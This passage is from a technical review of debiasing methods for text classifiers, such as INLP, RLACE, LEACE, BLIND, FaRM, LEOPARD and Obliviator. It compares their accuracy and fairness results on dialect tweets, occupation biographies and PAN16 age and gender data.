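Instead of training two networks against each other, projection methods take a finished representation and delete the directions that reveal the group. SentDebias finds these directions from word lists. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns them from labelled texts. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the group, treats the classifier's weights, w, as a direction, and removes that direction from every vector with the same kind of projection as SentDebias. That classifier can no longer use the new vectors to predict the group, but a new one may still be able to, so INLP repeats these steps until no linear classifier beats chance.

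Take four tweets with two-dimensional vectors. The second number is positive for happy tweets and negative for sad ones.

| Tweet | Original | After one INLP round | After removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, happy | (2, 2) | (1.2, 2.4) | (0, 2) |
| AAE, sad | (0, −2) | (−0.8, −1.6) | (0, −2) |
| SAE, happy | (0, 2) | (0.8, 1.6) | (0, 2) |
| SAE, sad | (−2, −2) | (−1.2, −2.4) | (0, −2) |

The best linear classifier for dialect has weights w = (2, −1) and gives both AAE tweets a score of 2 and both SAE tweets a score of −2. INLP removes this direction, which leaves all four vectors on one line. But a classifier that labels a tweet AAE when its first number is above 1 still gets three of the four right, so INLP needs a second round. Because the vectors have only two dimensions, that round reduces them all to (0, 0), which removes the information about mood as well as dialect.

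Removing the direction (1, 0) instead makes the two dialects identical in one step and leaves the mood intact. The direction that best predicts a group is therefore not always the best one to remove. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for linear regression and designed RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) to look for the better direction. RLACE chooses a fixed number of directions to remove, trying to maximize the error of a linear classifier that is trained to predict the group as well as possible from what remains. The set of possible projections is awkward to search, so RLACE searches a larger, smoother set that contains it and then converts the result into a projection.

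In an experiment on BERT's representations of biographies, removing one direction with RLACE brought gender prediction close to chance, while INLP had to remove about 100. According to *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single well-chosen projection of word vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that every projection also shortens the vectors, so enough projections would reduce them to zero.

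INLP and RLACE protect only against linear classifiers. After either method, a small neural network could still recover the gender associated with a word from its vector at least 85% of the time. The methods therefore suit a text classifier's last layer, which is linear, but not a deeper network placed on top of the edited vectors.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on the dialect tweets, using an older network trained to predict emojis. On balanced data, accuracy fell from 76% to 75% and the true-positive gap narrowed from 19 to 16 points. When they used an 80/20 split to make dialect and sentiment correlate, accuracy fell much further, from 84% to 67%.

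### Giving less weight to easy examples

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, tried to debias BERT and its successor DeBERTa without editing their vectors. They reduced the influence of training texts that a classifier could get right by a shortcut, such as judging the mood from the dialect. While the model is being fine-tuned, a small linear detector reads its representation of each text. The loss for a text is

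−(1 − p_s)^γ log p_y

Here p_y is the probability the main classifier gives to the correct label, and p_s is the probability the detector gives to the correct answer to its own question. With γ = 2, a text gets a weight of 0.01 when p_s is 0.9 and 0.16 when p_s is 0.6. Training the detector does not change the main model.

In the first version, the detector predicts the author's demographic group, so texts that reveal the group count for less. The second, BLIND, needs no demographic labels. Its detector predicts whether the main classifier will label the text correctly, without access to the correct label. Orgad and Belinkov reason that if the detector can easily predict success, the classifier is probably relying on a simple feature, which may be demographic.

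The comparison also included several other methods. FairBatch adjusts how many examples of each group go into a training batch. JTT ("just train twice") trains one model, then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong. A control run used BLIND with random labels for the detector. INLP and RLACE edited the vectors of already fine-tuned models.

The sentiment experiment used 100,000 tweets. The training data had a 70/30 skew between dialect and mood, but the test data were balanced. The table gives averages over five random seeds. The gap is the root mean square of the true-positive gaps for happy and sad tweets, in percentage points.

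| Method | BERT accuracy | BERT gap | DeBERTa accuracy | DeBERTa gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 77.9 | 26.7 | 77.5 | 27.0 |
| Reweighting with race labels | 76.2 | 12.4 | 76.6 | 17.7 |
| BLIND | 76.1 | 24.0 | 78.2 | 24.3 |
| Control | 78.0 | 25.3 | 78.3 | 24.3 |
| JTT | 76.7 | 19.4 | 77.0 | 18.5 |
| FairBatch | 76.1 | 21.0 | 76.3 | 20.3 |
| INLP | 75.6 | 19.6 | 63.3 | 8.6 |
| RLACE | 73.5 | 14.2 | 74.8 | 16.8 |

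Reweighting with race labels has the best results on BERT. It more than halved the gap and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, while RLACE lost 4.4 points and left a slightly larger gap. Before debiasing, the classifier predicted "happy" much more often for one dialect than for the other. Afterwards it predicted "happy" about equally often for both, but the published scores imply that it was about 12 points more accurate on one dialect, for both happy and sad tweets. Better features for the other dialect would probably reduce this remaining gap more than further debiasing would.

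BLIND is less convincing here. Orgad and Belinkov report a significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, but the control is the fairer comparison, and BLIND's gap is only 1.3 points smaller than the control's on BERT and no smaller on DeBERTa. Their summary table obscures this because it seems to list BERT's control figures under DeBERTa, so the figures here come from their detailed results.

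The success detector may also have learned very little. It was right 76% of the time for sentiment, but a detector that always predicted success would have done about as well, because the main classifier was right about 76% of the time. BLIND reduced the weight of 94% of the tweets that the main classifier got right, but only 22% of those it got wrong. JTT, which also trains without race labels, reduced the gap much more, although Orgad and Belinkov used race labels to help choose its settings.

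The same comparison was also run on occupations in biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. It leaves out FairBatch, because that method handles only two labels, and adds scrubbing, which deletes names and gendered words such as "she" from the text.

| Method | BERT accuracy | BERT gap | DeBERTa accuracy | DeBERTa gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 86.4 | 13.6 | 86.4 | 13.4 |
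| Reweighting with gender labels | 83.4 | 12.2 | 82.9 | 11.3 |
| BLIND | 82.6 | 13.7 | 83.5 | 12.3 |
| Scrubbing | 86.3 | 12.3 | 85.8 | 10.7 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 13.6 | 84.1 | 14.0 |
| INLP | 85.3 | 13.1 | 85.2 | 12.2 |
| RLACE | 86.6 | 13.1 | 86.8 | 12.6 |

Reweighting with gender labels and reweighting with BLIND both lost about three points or slightly more, and BLIND did not reduce BERT's gap. Scrubbing reduced the gaps as much as reweighting with gender labels did, and lost at most 0.6 points. Reweighting looks better on another measure, the correlation between the size of an occupation's gap and its share of women. On BERT, this correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.60 with gender labels, 0.69 with BLIND and 0.70 with scrubbing.

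The accuracy losses arose partly because Orgad and Belinkov picked the strongest reweighting that kept accuracy above 95% of the best they had achieved, which allows a loss of about four points for occupations. A stricter limit would have produced a smaller loss and presumably a smaller effect on fairness. The results also don't show that removing gender bias reduces accuracy more than removing racial bias, because the gender task has 28 labels and the race task has two.

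### Why the same method can be cheap on one encoder and costly on another

In the sentiment experiment, INLP lost 2.3 points on BERT and 14.2 on DeBERTa. RLACE lost more on BERT (4.4 points) than on DeBERTa (2.7), so DeBERTa isn't always harder to debias.

INLP's result on DeBERTa is an average of five very different runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points across seeds, compared with 2.3 on BERT. If no run exceeded 78% accuracy, at least one must have been below 50%, which is worse than guessing on balanced data. INLP probably worked tolerably well in some runs and made the classifier useless in others. That would also explain why its gap of 8.6 points is the smallest in the table, as with SentDebias's small gaps on the hate speech tweets.

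Projection does the most damage when the directions it removes also contain information the task needs. Fine-tuning a model to separate happy tweets from sad ones may concentrate nearly all the information about sentiment in one direction. If AAE tweets in the training data are mostly happy, that direction also predicts dialect, and INLP may remove it in an early round. How closely the sentiment and dialect directions align can vary with the encoder and the random seed. To prevent this, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020 training each dialect classifier only on tweets with the same sentiment label, so that it can't use sentiment to predict dialect.

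With many labels, fine-tuning can make a classifier more robust to projection instead. In the 2022 experiment on biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues compressed BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions and removed either one direction or 100. These are the accuracies for predicting occupation:

| Method | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.1 | 85.1 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 78.9 | 85.1 |
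| RLACE, 100 directions | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 79.1 | 85.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 71.9 | 85.0 |

Frozen BERT lost seven points when INLP removed 100 directions, while fine-tuned BERT lost almost none. Frozen BERT has not been trained to predict occupations, so the information it uses to do so is probably spread thinly over many directions, and each projection removes a little of it. Fine-tuning strengthens the directions that separate the occupations, and there are enough of them that losing a few does little harm. Neither model lost points when INLP removed only one direction, but gender could still be recovered more than 93% of the time.

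### Newer results on the tweets

In 2024, Kuzmin and colleagues used BERTweet, a BERT-type model pretrained on tweets. They trained it on 100,000 of the dialect tweets, with an 80/20 skew between dialect and sentiment, and tested it on balanced data. They also used LEACE, which prevents linear classifiers from recovering a tweet's group while changing the vectors as little as possible. Their fairness score is 100 when the groups have equal true-positive rates.

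| Method | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| Adversarial training | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Rebalanced training data | 74.8 | 85.5 |
| LEACE on all tweets | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| LEACE on selected tweets | 73.9 | 86.7 |
| INLP | 65.9 | 77.3 |

On test tweets where dialect and mood were unrelated, every method except INLP raised accuracy as well as fairness, with adversarial training gaining about two points. Accuracy rose because the undebiased classifier had learned to judge mood partly from dialect, which led to mistakes on these tweets. On test tweets with the same skew as the training data, dialect does help predict mood, and adversarial training lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 72.0%.

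Kuzmin and colleagues compared each tweet's predicted probabilities before and after LEACE, and used the debiased prediction only for the tweets where the two differed most, at most 15% of them. This selective approach was fairer than debiasing every prediction. It also requires no retraining, so it could help someone correct a classifier already in use.

The newest experiment, from October 2026, uses frozen BERT again. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each vector into a code of 512 numbers and a second to rebuild the vector from the code and the race label. Because the second network receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the code and the label. They aim to hide race from both linear and nonlinear classifiers without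 using the sentiment labels.

At a demographic parity gap of about 3 points, the new method's sentiment accuracy was roughly 69%, compared with about 67% for the supervised version of Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, and about 60% for the unsupervised version. At a true-positive gap of about 4 points, the new method's accuracy was roughly 70%. These figures somewhat overstate typical performance because Simai and colleagues report the best of five seeds for each method.

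They also tried to predict race from the codes with three other kinds of classifier. On the sentiment data, all three had accuracy within about a point of 63.1%, the score from always answering "SAE". On the mention data, where chance is 50%, the best reached 57.3%. A direct statistical test detected no dependence between code and race in samples of 1,000 tweets from either dataset, but with 5,000 tweets it detected dependence in 10 of 20 samples for sentiment and 13 of 20 for mentions.

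## Occupations in biographies and gender

Erasing gender from BERT's vectors of biographies has usually lowered accuracy far more than erasing race from its vectors of tweets. In 2022, a method that left almost no recoverable gender information lowered the accuracy of occupation predictions by 25 points. In October 2026, another method left about as little and lowered accuracy by six to eight points. The link between gender and occupation makes a loss unavoidable only for classifiers more accurate than these.

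### How strongly gender and occupation are linked

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied occupation classifiers on a large collection of online biographies, each labeled with one of 28 occupations and one of two genders. A version that later researchers use contains 399,423 biographies, of which about 54% describe men and 30% describe professors. The gender label refers to the person the text is about, and most texts contain a first name or pronouns, so a second classifier can recover gender from frozen BERT's vectors more than 99% of the time.

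De-Arteaga and colleagues found that true-positive gaps follow the existing gender balance, so a classifier tends to miss women more often in occupations with few women. Some bias remained after they deleted names and pronouns. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, which used frozen BERT, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its true-positive gap was 0.84.

Such gaps can make an imbalance worse. Suppose women are 20 of 100 surgeons, and a recruiter's classifier finds 60% of the female surgeons and 75% of the male ones. It finds 12 women and 60 men, so women are 20% of the surgeons but only 17% of those it finds.

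The strength of the link between occupation and gender also limits how accurate a classifier can be after complete erasure. This limit can be estimated from an experiment in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022). Their fine-tuned BERT had an F-measure of 99.9 for occupation. Other researchers report accuracies of only 85% to 86%, so the texts may have included job titles. Because the predictions almost always matched the true labels, differences between the predictions for women and men show how much their real occupations differ. The absolute differences between the share of women and the share of men in each of the 28 occupations add up to 0.46. Half of this, 0.23, is the share of women who would need a different occupation for the two distributions to match.

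Zhao and Gordon's bound extends to 28 labels. Under demographic parity, the error rates for women and men must sum to at least 0.23. Women make up 46.3% of the data, so the overall error rate is lowest, at 10.7%, when all the errors are on women's biographies. Accuracy can therefore be at most about 89%. In two other experiments, frozen BERT's predictions for women and men differed by 0.57 in total. If the true occupations differed that much, the maximum accuracy would be 87%. Frozen BERT starts at about 80%, so the bound does not require it to lose any accuracy.

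By a similar calculation, someone who knew only a person's true occupation could guess the person's gender correctly between 58% and 65% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing "man". Leakage of roughly 58% to 65% is therefore harmless, and a method can reduce leakage to that level without removing any information about occupation.

### Why linear erasure leaves gender recoverable

LEACE, the linear method from the tweet experiments, hides gender from linear classifiers by giving women's and men's vectors the same average. But two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each vector has two numbers and each occupation has as many women as men:

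| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Lawyer | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Both genders have an average of (0, 0). But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn to use this product to predict gender.

BERT's vectors seem to contain many patterns that a neural network can use to identify gender. After LEACE, a network still identified gender correctly 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.4% before. Occupation accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.8%, but LEACE had removed very little of the gender information the network needed.

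### FaRM: scattering the vectors

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi designed FaRM (fairness-aware rate maximization) to stop neural networks from recovering gender too. It uses the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits per vector it takes to store a set of vectors to within a given precision ε. For n vectors of length d, collected in a table Z, it is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + d / (n ε²) · Z Zᵀ)

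The number of bits is small if the vectors resemble each other and large if they point in many directions. Let R_g(Z) be the average of this quantity when calculated separately for women and men and weighted by group size. Without occupation labels, FaRM trains a four-layer network to transform BERT's frozen vectors so that

R_g(Z) + R(Z)

is as large as possible, while every vector keeps the same length. The first term scatters each gender's vectors in all directions, which should make the two groups overlap. The second preserves variety in the whole set.

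With occupation labels, FaRM fine-tunes BERT itself and minimizes

L_occupation − λ (R_g(Z) − R(Z))

The difference in brackets is never above zero, and it reaches zero when both genders' vectors have the same spread around the origin. A difference of zero does not guarantee that gender has been erased. If every woman's vector were the single number 1 and every man's were −1, the spreads would be equal because the formula uses squares, but gender would still be obvious from the sign.

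These are the 2022 results for frozen BERT without occupation labels. The gaps are again root mean squares, in percentage points.

| Method | Occupation accuracy | Gender recovered | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.9 | 99.6 | 17.1 |
| INLP | 77.8 | 94.9 | 9.6 |
| FaRM | 55.8 | 55.6 | 7.9 |

FaRM removed nearly all the gender information that a neural network could detect, while INLP, which repeatedly deletes linear directions, left most of it. But someone who cares about the classifier's errors might well prefer INLP, because it achieved about four fifths of FaRM's reduction in the gender gap with an eighth of the accuracy loss.

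Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi suggest that FaRM lost so much accuracy because gender and occupation are correlated, citing a bound by Zhao and Gordon. The correlation can't fully explain the loss, since the bound would allow an accuracy of at least 87%. Part of the loss probably occurs because FaRM pushes women's vectors apart, including those of female nurses, whose similarity helps a classifier recognize their occupation. A shallower network or shorter training preserved more accuracy but also left much more gender information.

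### LEOPARD: choosing how many dimensions to keep

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), deletes directions from the vectors, as INLP does. It chooses them so that the remaining vectors of women and men have the same distribution, a much stricter condition than equal averages. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(woman, woman) + mean k(man, man) − 2 × mean k(woman, man)

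Here k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) is a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the nurse and lawyer example, with σ² = 2, the average similarity is 0.57 within each gender and 0.37 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.40, so MMD detects the pattern that the averages don't show.

The better version of LEOPARD first applies a form of LEACE and then keeps a chosen number of BERT's 768 dimensions:

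| Dimensions kept | Gender recovered | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 600 | 86.3 | 76.7 |
| 400 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Reducing gender leakage from 99.4% to 59.7% lowered occupation accuracy by ten points. Reducing it by another 5.6 points lowered accuracy by a further 16 points. At about 56% leakage, LEOPARD was ten points more accurate than FaRM had been in 2022.

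A steep fall at the end is plausible because occupation itself reveals gender at that stage. The small number of dimensions does not fully explain the fall. Without the LEACE step, LEOPARD chose 50 different dimensions that gave an accuracy of 67.9%, although a second classifier could recover gender from them 69.0% of the time.

Most of the improvement in fairness came with the reduction to 350 dimensions. At that point, accuracy was 72.7%, the true-positive gap had narrowed from 15.6 to 10.4 points, and the correlation between the gaps and the share of women had dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Going down to 50 dimensions nearly eliminated the correlation, but it lowered accuracy by another 18.6 points and narrowed the gap by only 2.2 more.

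Even with 50 dimensions, the differences between women's and men's predicted occupations still added up to 0.29, about half the original 0.57, although gender recovery was within a point of chance. This can happen because the data include more men than women. If men are also a slight majority of the people predicted to be teachers, for example, knowing that prediction doesn't improve on always guessing "man".

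### Obliviator: removing dependence in rounds

Obliviator (2026) replaces the vectors with new ones that depend as little as possible on gender. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n biographies, let K hold the similarity between every pair of vectors and L the similarity between every pair of gender labels. The matrix H subtracts averages. Then

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²

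Suppose a group has two women and two men, and similarity is 1 for identical items and 0 for different ones. HSIC is 0.25 if the women share one vector and the men share another, and 0 if one woman and one man have each vector.

Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a small neural network to produce vectors with low dependence on gender. The training also rewards dependence on BERT's original vectors, on the vectors from the previous round and, where available, on the occupation labels.
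2. It looks for functions of the new vectors that follow those same three things closely but have no correlation with gender. The values of these functions become the vectors for the next round.

The second step makes occupation information more prominent before the next removal. Without it, training tends to lose information that is only faintly detectable in the vectors. With a single network and no alternation, recovery of both gender and occupation fell at first, then began to oscillate before erasure was complete.

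One of these single networks appeared to work, because neural networks could no longer recover gender from its output. But a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, could still recover it about 80% of the time. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* therefore reports the highest leakage found by any of ten classifiers. The failure also casts doubt on earlier results that rely on a single kind of classifier, including FaRM's.

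### The October 2026 method: rebuilding the vector

Simai and colleagues also use HSIC to remove gender, but they have a different way of preserving everything else. In their autoencoder, the pair of networks from the tweet experiments, e(x) is the code for BERT's vector x, and the decoder d rebuilds x from the code and the gender label c. Training minimizes

mean ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), c)

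They justify the first term with an identity. If the code Z contains no information about gender C, the information it keeps about the vector X is

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the vector when gender is known, which depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the code is also known. A code therefore preserves the most information when the decoder can rebuild the vector exactly. Obliviator rewards high HSIC with the original vectors, which is a less reliable measure of preserved information because rescaling a code can change HSIC without changing how much information the code contains.

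Simai and colleagues ran both methods on frozen BERT, with leakage at about 56%, and again report each method's best seed.

| Method | Uses occupation labels | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 80.5 |
| Obliviator | no | about 56 |
| Obliviator | yes | about 61 |
| Autoencoder | no | about 74 |

The autoencoder also loses accuracy more gradually than LEOPARD as leakage falls. Training for 200 epochs gave 76.3% accuracy and 60.4% leakage, while training for 500 gave 72.3% accuracy and 54.7% leakage. Three other kinds of classifier recovered gender from the autoencoder's codes between 54% and 57% of the time.

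Simai and colleagues prove that their method preserves everything except gender under ideal conditions, one of which is that all other information in the text is independent of gender. Occupation does not meet this condition. To test the effect of such dependence, they ran a simulation with three hidden quantities and made one of them increasingly dependent on the attribute to be erased. The attribute was unrecoverable at every level of dependence, and the two independent quantities remained almost intact. The dependent quantity was gradually lost as the dependence grew, but most of it remained when the dependence was moderate. If biographies behave similarly, the autoencoder mainly removes the part of the occupation information that also reveals gender.

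### Fine-tuning and occupation labels

Fine-tuning BERT on occupations before or during erasure seems to reduce the loss of accuracy, but the clearest evidence is unreliable. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi combined FaRM with fine-tuning, the F-measure for occupation was 99.9 both with and without FaRM. The F-measure for recovering gender fell only from 8.3 to 7.4 points above the majority baseline. Someone who knew only the occupation could predict gender about as well, so by this measure FaRM had little left to remove.

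But their classifier probably missed a lot. In the Obliviator experiments, leakage from fine-tuned BERT was apparently 99.4% before erasure, and even the best earlier method left it 14 points above chance. The unchanged F-measure therefore doesn't show that complete erasure would leave performance intact.

Obliviator better shows what fine-tuning can do. On fine-tuned BERT, occupation accuracy was still about 85% at an intermediate stage, when leakage was about 60%. Frozen BERT doesn't reach 85% even without erasure. Correct occupation labels alone could produce 60% leakage, so high accuracy at this point is unsurprising.

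Occupation labels help because they let a debiasing method protect occupation information directly. Without them, the method must try to preserve everything in the vector that is unrelated to gender, and it may lose information about occupation while keeping details irrelevant to the task. The labels mattered most late in the process, after the easily separated gender information had been removed. On fine-tuned BERT without occupation labels, Obliviator preserved occupation well at first but began to lose it as more gender information was removed.

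Labels require annotated data, though, and vectors shaped to preserve occupation may not suit another task. The choice of method matters more than labels do. The autoencoder without labels was about 13 points more accurate than Obliviator with them.

### Why race in tweets was cheaper to erase

Obliviator, with task labels and fine-tuned BERT, erased race from the dialect tweets with minimal loss of accuracy on both sentiment and mention detection. For mention detection, either task labels or fine-tuning alone preserved most of the accuracy. On biographies, accuracy fell much further as gender leakage approached chance, with or without task labels.

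Several differences between the tasks could explain this, including how strongly the protected attribute correlates with the task label. The mention data has equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and for each task label, while the proportion of women in the biographies varies by occupation. Obliviator also lost much more accuracy on tweets when the researchers made dialect and sentiment correlate, which suggests that correlation matters a good deal.

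The number of labels may also matter, because each of the many directions that separate 28 occupations may overlap with information about gender. Having many labels may have a benefit too. Occupation labels helped less on frozen BERT than mention labels did, and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* suggests this is because information about 28 occupations is already prominent in the vectors.

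The two tasks also differ in how much accuracy a classifier can lose. Always answering "professor" is right about 30% of the time, so an occupation classifier with 80% accuracy can lose about 50 points before it does no better than that. Always answering "happy" is right for 55% of the tweets, so a sentiment classifier with 75% accuracy can lose only about 20. For all these reasons, the comparison does not show that gender is harder to erase than race.

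### Does the loss come from the model or the world?

Researchers also tried Obliviator on frozen vectors from GPT-2 (2019), the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 (2024) and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (2024). GPT-2's trade-off curve was close to BERT's, while Llama's and DeepSeek's were better. With occupation labels, DeepSeek lost only a little accuracy even at complete erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* concludes that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link".

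Simai and colleagues reran Obliviator on the same models and compared it with their autoencoder. The ranges cover Obliviator with and without occupation labels, and most of the figures are approximate readings from curves.

| Model | No erasure | Gender recovered | Obliviator | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5 | 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | – | 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek | 84.8 | 57 | 50–70 | 76 |
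| Llama | 83.4 | 63 | 66–74 | 81 |

These results support half of the conclusion. Every model and method uses the same biographies, so the real link between gender and occupation is the same for all of them. Yet on BERT alone, accuracy at 56% leakage ranges from 56% to 74% depending on the method, a difference the real link can't explain. Even with that link, an accuracy of 87% to 89% is possible after complete erasure, which none of these models reaches even before erasure.

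The evidence that more capable models separate gender from occupation more cleanly is weaker. With the autoencoder, DeepSeek lost about 8.5 points and BERT about 6.5 at almost the same leakage. Obliviator with labels lost about 15 points on DeepSeek in this rerun, a considerable loss. Llama looks best in the table partly because its leakage was still 63%, a level at which occupation information could in principle remain intact.

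The models differ in vector size and in how their tokens are used, as well as in capability. Llama's vectors have 2,048 numbers and DeepSeek's have 4,096, compared with 768 for BERT and GPT-2, which gives a method more room to separate the two kinds of information. BERT's results use the classification token, which means little before fine-tuning, while the other models' results average all tokens. Averaging BERT's tokens as well would have made the comparison fairer.

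The fairness results don't clearly favour DeepSeek either. Obliviator reduced the true-positive gap from 15.7 to 4.6 points on BERT and from 15.2 to 6.6 on DeepSeek. The differences between women's and men's predicted occupations fell from 0.57 to 0.41 on BERT and to 0.34 on DeepSeek. Complete erasure would have brought both close to zero, so some gender information must have remained in the vectors used for this test.

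The real-world link between gender and occupation will matter more as classifiers improve. A classifier with 95% accuracy would have to lose at least six points to satisfy parity on these biographies, however cleanly its vectors separated gender from occupation. Researchers could directly measure the model's and the method's share of the loss by erasing gender from a sample with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The minimum loss would then be zero, so the real imbalance could not explain any loss that remained.

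## Age and gender in the same tweets, removed singly and together

PAN16 is a collection of tweets labeled with each author's age and gender. Researchers use it for one task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, so the two attributes can be compared on the same texts. With BERT, removing either attribute usually changes accuracy by about a point or less. Removing both has a similarly small effect if a method trains for both at once. Combining two separately trained removals sometimes lowers accuracy, and sometimes restores some of the information that each had removed.

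### The authors and the task

The tweets come from 436 people, with up to 1,000 tweets each. According to Liu and colleagues, annotators judged gender from each person's name and profile photo, and estimated age from the birth date or the start of a degree on the person's LinkedIn profile. These labels do not depend on the tweets' wording, unlike the dialect labels in the sentiment data.

Elazar and Goldberg, who set up the task, saw no inherent link between mentioning someone in a tweet and the writer's age or gender. They compared writers aged 18 to 34 with older ones. Most of the later BERT experiments use 200,000 tweets, half of which mention someone, and five age groups: 18–24 (7% of tweets), 25–34 (34%), 35–49 (40%), 50–64 (18%) and 65 or over (1%).

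These later experiments measure leakage as the average success rate across groups, so chance is 50% for gender and 20% for age. The oldest group counts for a fifth of the age score, although its 2,000 or so tweets could come from as few as two people. The researchers also split the data at random, so the same people may appear in the training and test data. A second classifier could then get someone's age right by recognizing their writing. This is a real concern because Barrett and colleagues' gender predictor, trained on these people's tweets, hardly worked on other people's.

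### Weighting the words

In *The Authors Matter*, Liu and colleagues tried to stop classifiers from relying on words that reveal the author's group. They first trained one network to detect mentions and another to predict the author's group, then estimated which words each relied on. The two sets of words overlapped more when the training data linked mentions to one group.

Their debiasing method, Debiased-TC, therefore puts a "corrector" in front of the classifier. It gives each word vector x a weight s, and the weights add up to one:

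(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) → (s₁x₁, s₂x₂, …, sₙxₙ)

A word with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the prediction. The corrector learns weights that help the main classifier and, through adversarial training, hinder a second network that predicts the author's group.

Liu and colleagues tested a convolutional and a recurrent network, but not BERT. As in their race experiment, they skewed the training data four to one. Tweets with mentions outnumbered those without by that ratio for men and for authors under 35, and the ratio was reversed for women and older authors. The gaps are in percentage points.

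| Network and attribute | Accuracy | False-positive gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, gender | 81.9 → 81.7 | 11.6 → 4.0 | 10.0 → 3.0 |
| Convolutional, age | 80.6 → 80.4 | 15.0 → 7.3 | 10.0 → 2.9 |
| Recurrent, gender | 83.5 → 81.8 | 10.6 → 5.4 | 8.3 → 3.7 |
| Recurrent, age | 82.8 → 80.2 | 13.1 → 7.6 | 7.3 → 2.7 |

The results are slightly worse for age than for gender. The false-positive gap remains larger for age on both networks. The F-measure for age falls by 0.5 and 3.3 points, while for gender it rises by 0.1 on one network and falls by 1.9 on the other. Liu and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also kept the version of each ordinary classifier that did best on validation data but always trained Debiased-TC for five epochs, which may account for some of its losses in F-measure.

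They conclude that their method maintains or even improves performance, but it improved only when race was the attribute removed. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 5 points on the dialect tweets and the English hate speech tweets, and fell in all four comparisons on PAN16. The difference may come from how many errors the shortcut caused in the original classifier. The published gaps imply that mentions were equally common in both groups of the test data, so anything the classifier had learned from the 4:1 skew could only cause errors. For mention detection on the dialect tweets, the convolutional network had a false-positive gap of 33 points between races, more than twice the gap for age or gender on PAN16. Removing a weaker shortcut prevents fewer errors, which may not make up for the useful words that lose weight.

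### From a recurrent network to BERT

With the small recurrent network that Elazar and Goldberg used in 2018, adversarial training on PAN16 was expensive. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, compared those results with their own on BERT. They put a small "scrubber" network between BERT and the classification layer, and trained both BERT and the scrubber to minimize

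L_task − λ H(p)

Here p is the set of probabilities that a second network assigns to the groups, and H is their entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. Rewarding the scrubber for making the second network wrong works badly with two groups, because the scrubber can make women look like men and vice versa. A new classifier can then still identify gender by reversing its answers.

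| Network and attribute | Accuracy | Attribute recovered, points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (2018), gender | 77.5 → 74.3 | 10.1 → 4.1 |
| Recurrent (2018), age | 74.7 → 70.1 | 9.4 → 5.7 |
| BERT (2021), gender | 89.7 → 89.8 | 18.5 → 0.8 |
| BERT (2021), age | 89.3 → 89.2 | 10.1 → 4.7 |

The loss in accuracy shrank from between three and five points to almost nothing with BERT, even though BERT contained more demographic information to begin with. The debiasing method also changed, so the table does not show whether the model or the method made the difference. Shao and colleagues found similarly tiny changes in accuracy for age and gender on English hate speech tweets.

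### Modules that switch on and off

Someone may want a model to ignore gender for some texts but not others. For example, the model needs gender information for a search about early signs of pregnancy but should not use it for a search about how to become a CEO. Three related experiments therefore store the debiasing in separate modules.

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, store a sparse list of changes to BERT's weights for each attribute. If θ is the original set of weights, the model without age or gender information is

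θ + δ_gender + δ_age

Each module δ changes at most 1% of the main model's weights. The modules were trained either after the main model was finished or in parallel with it, in which case training alternated between the main model and the modules in every batch.

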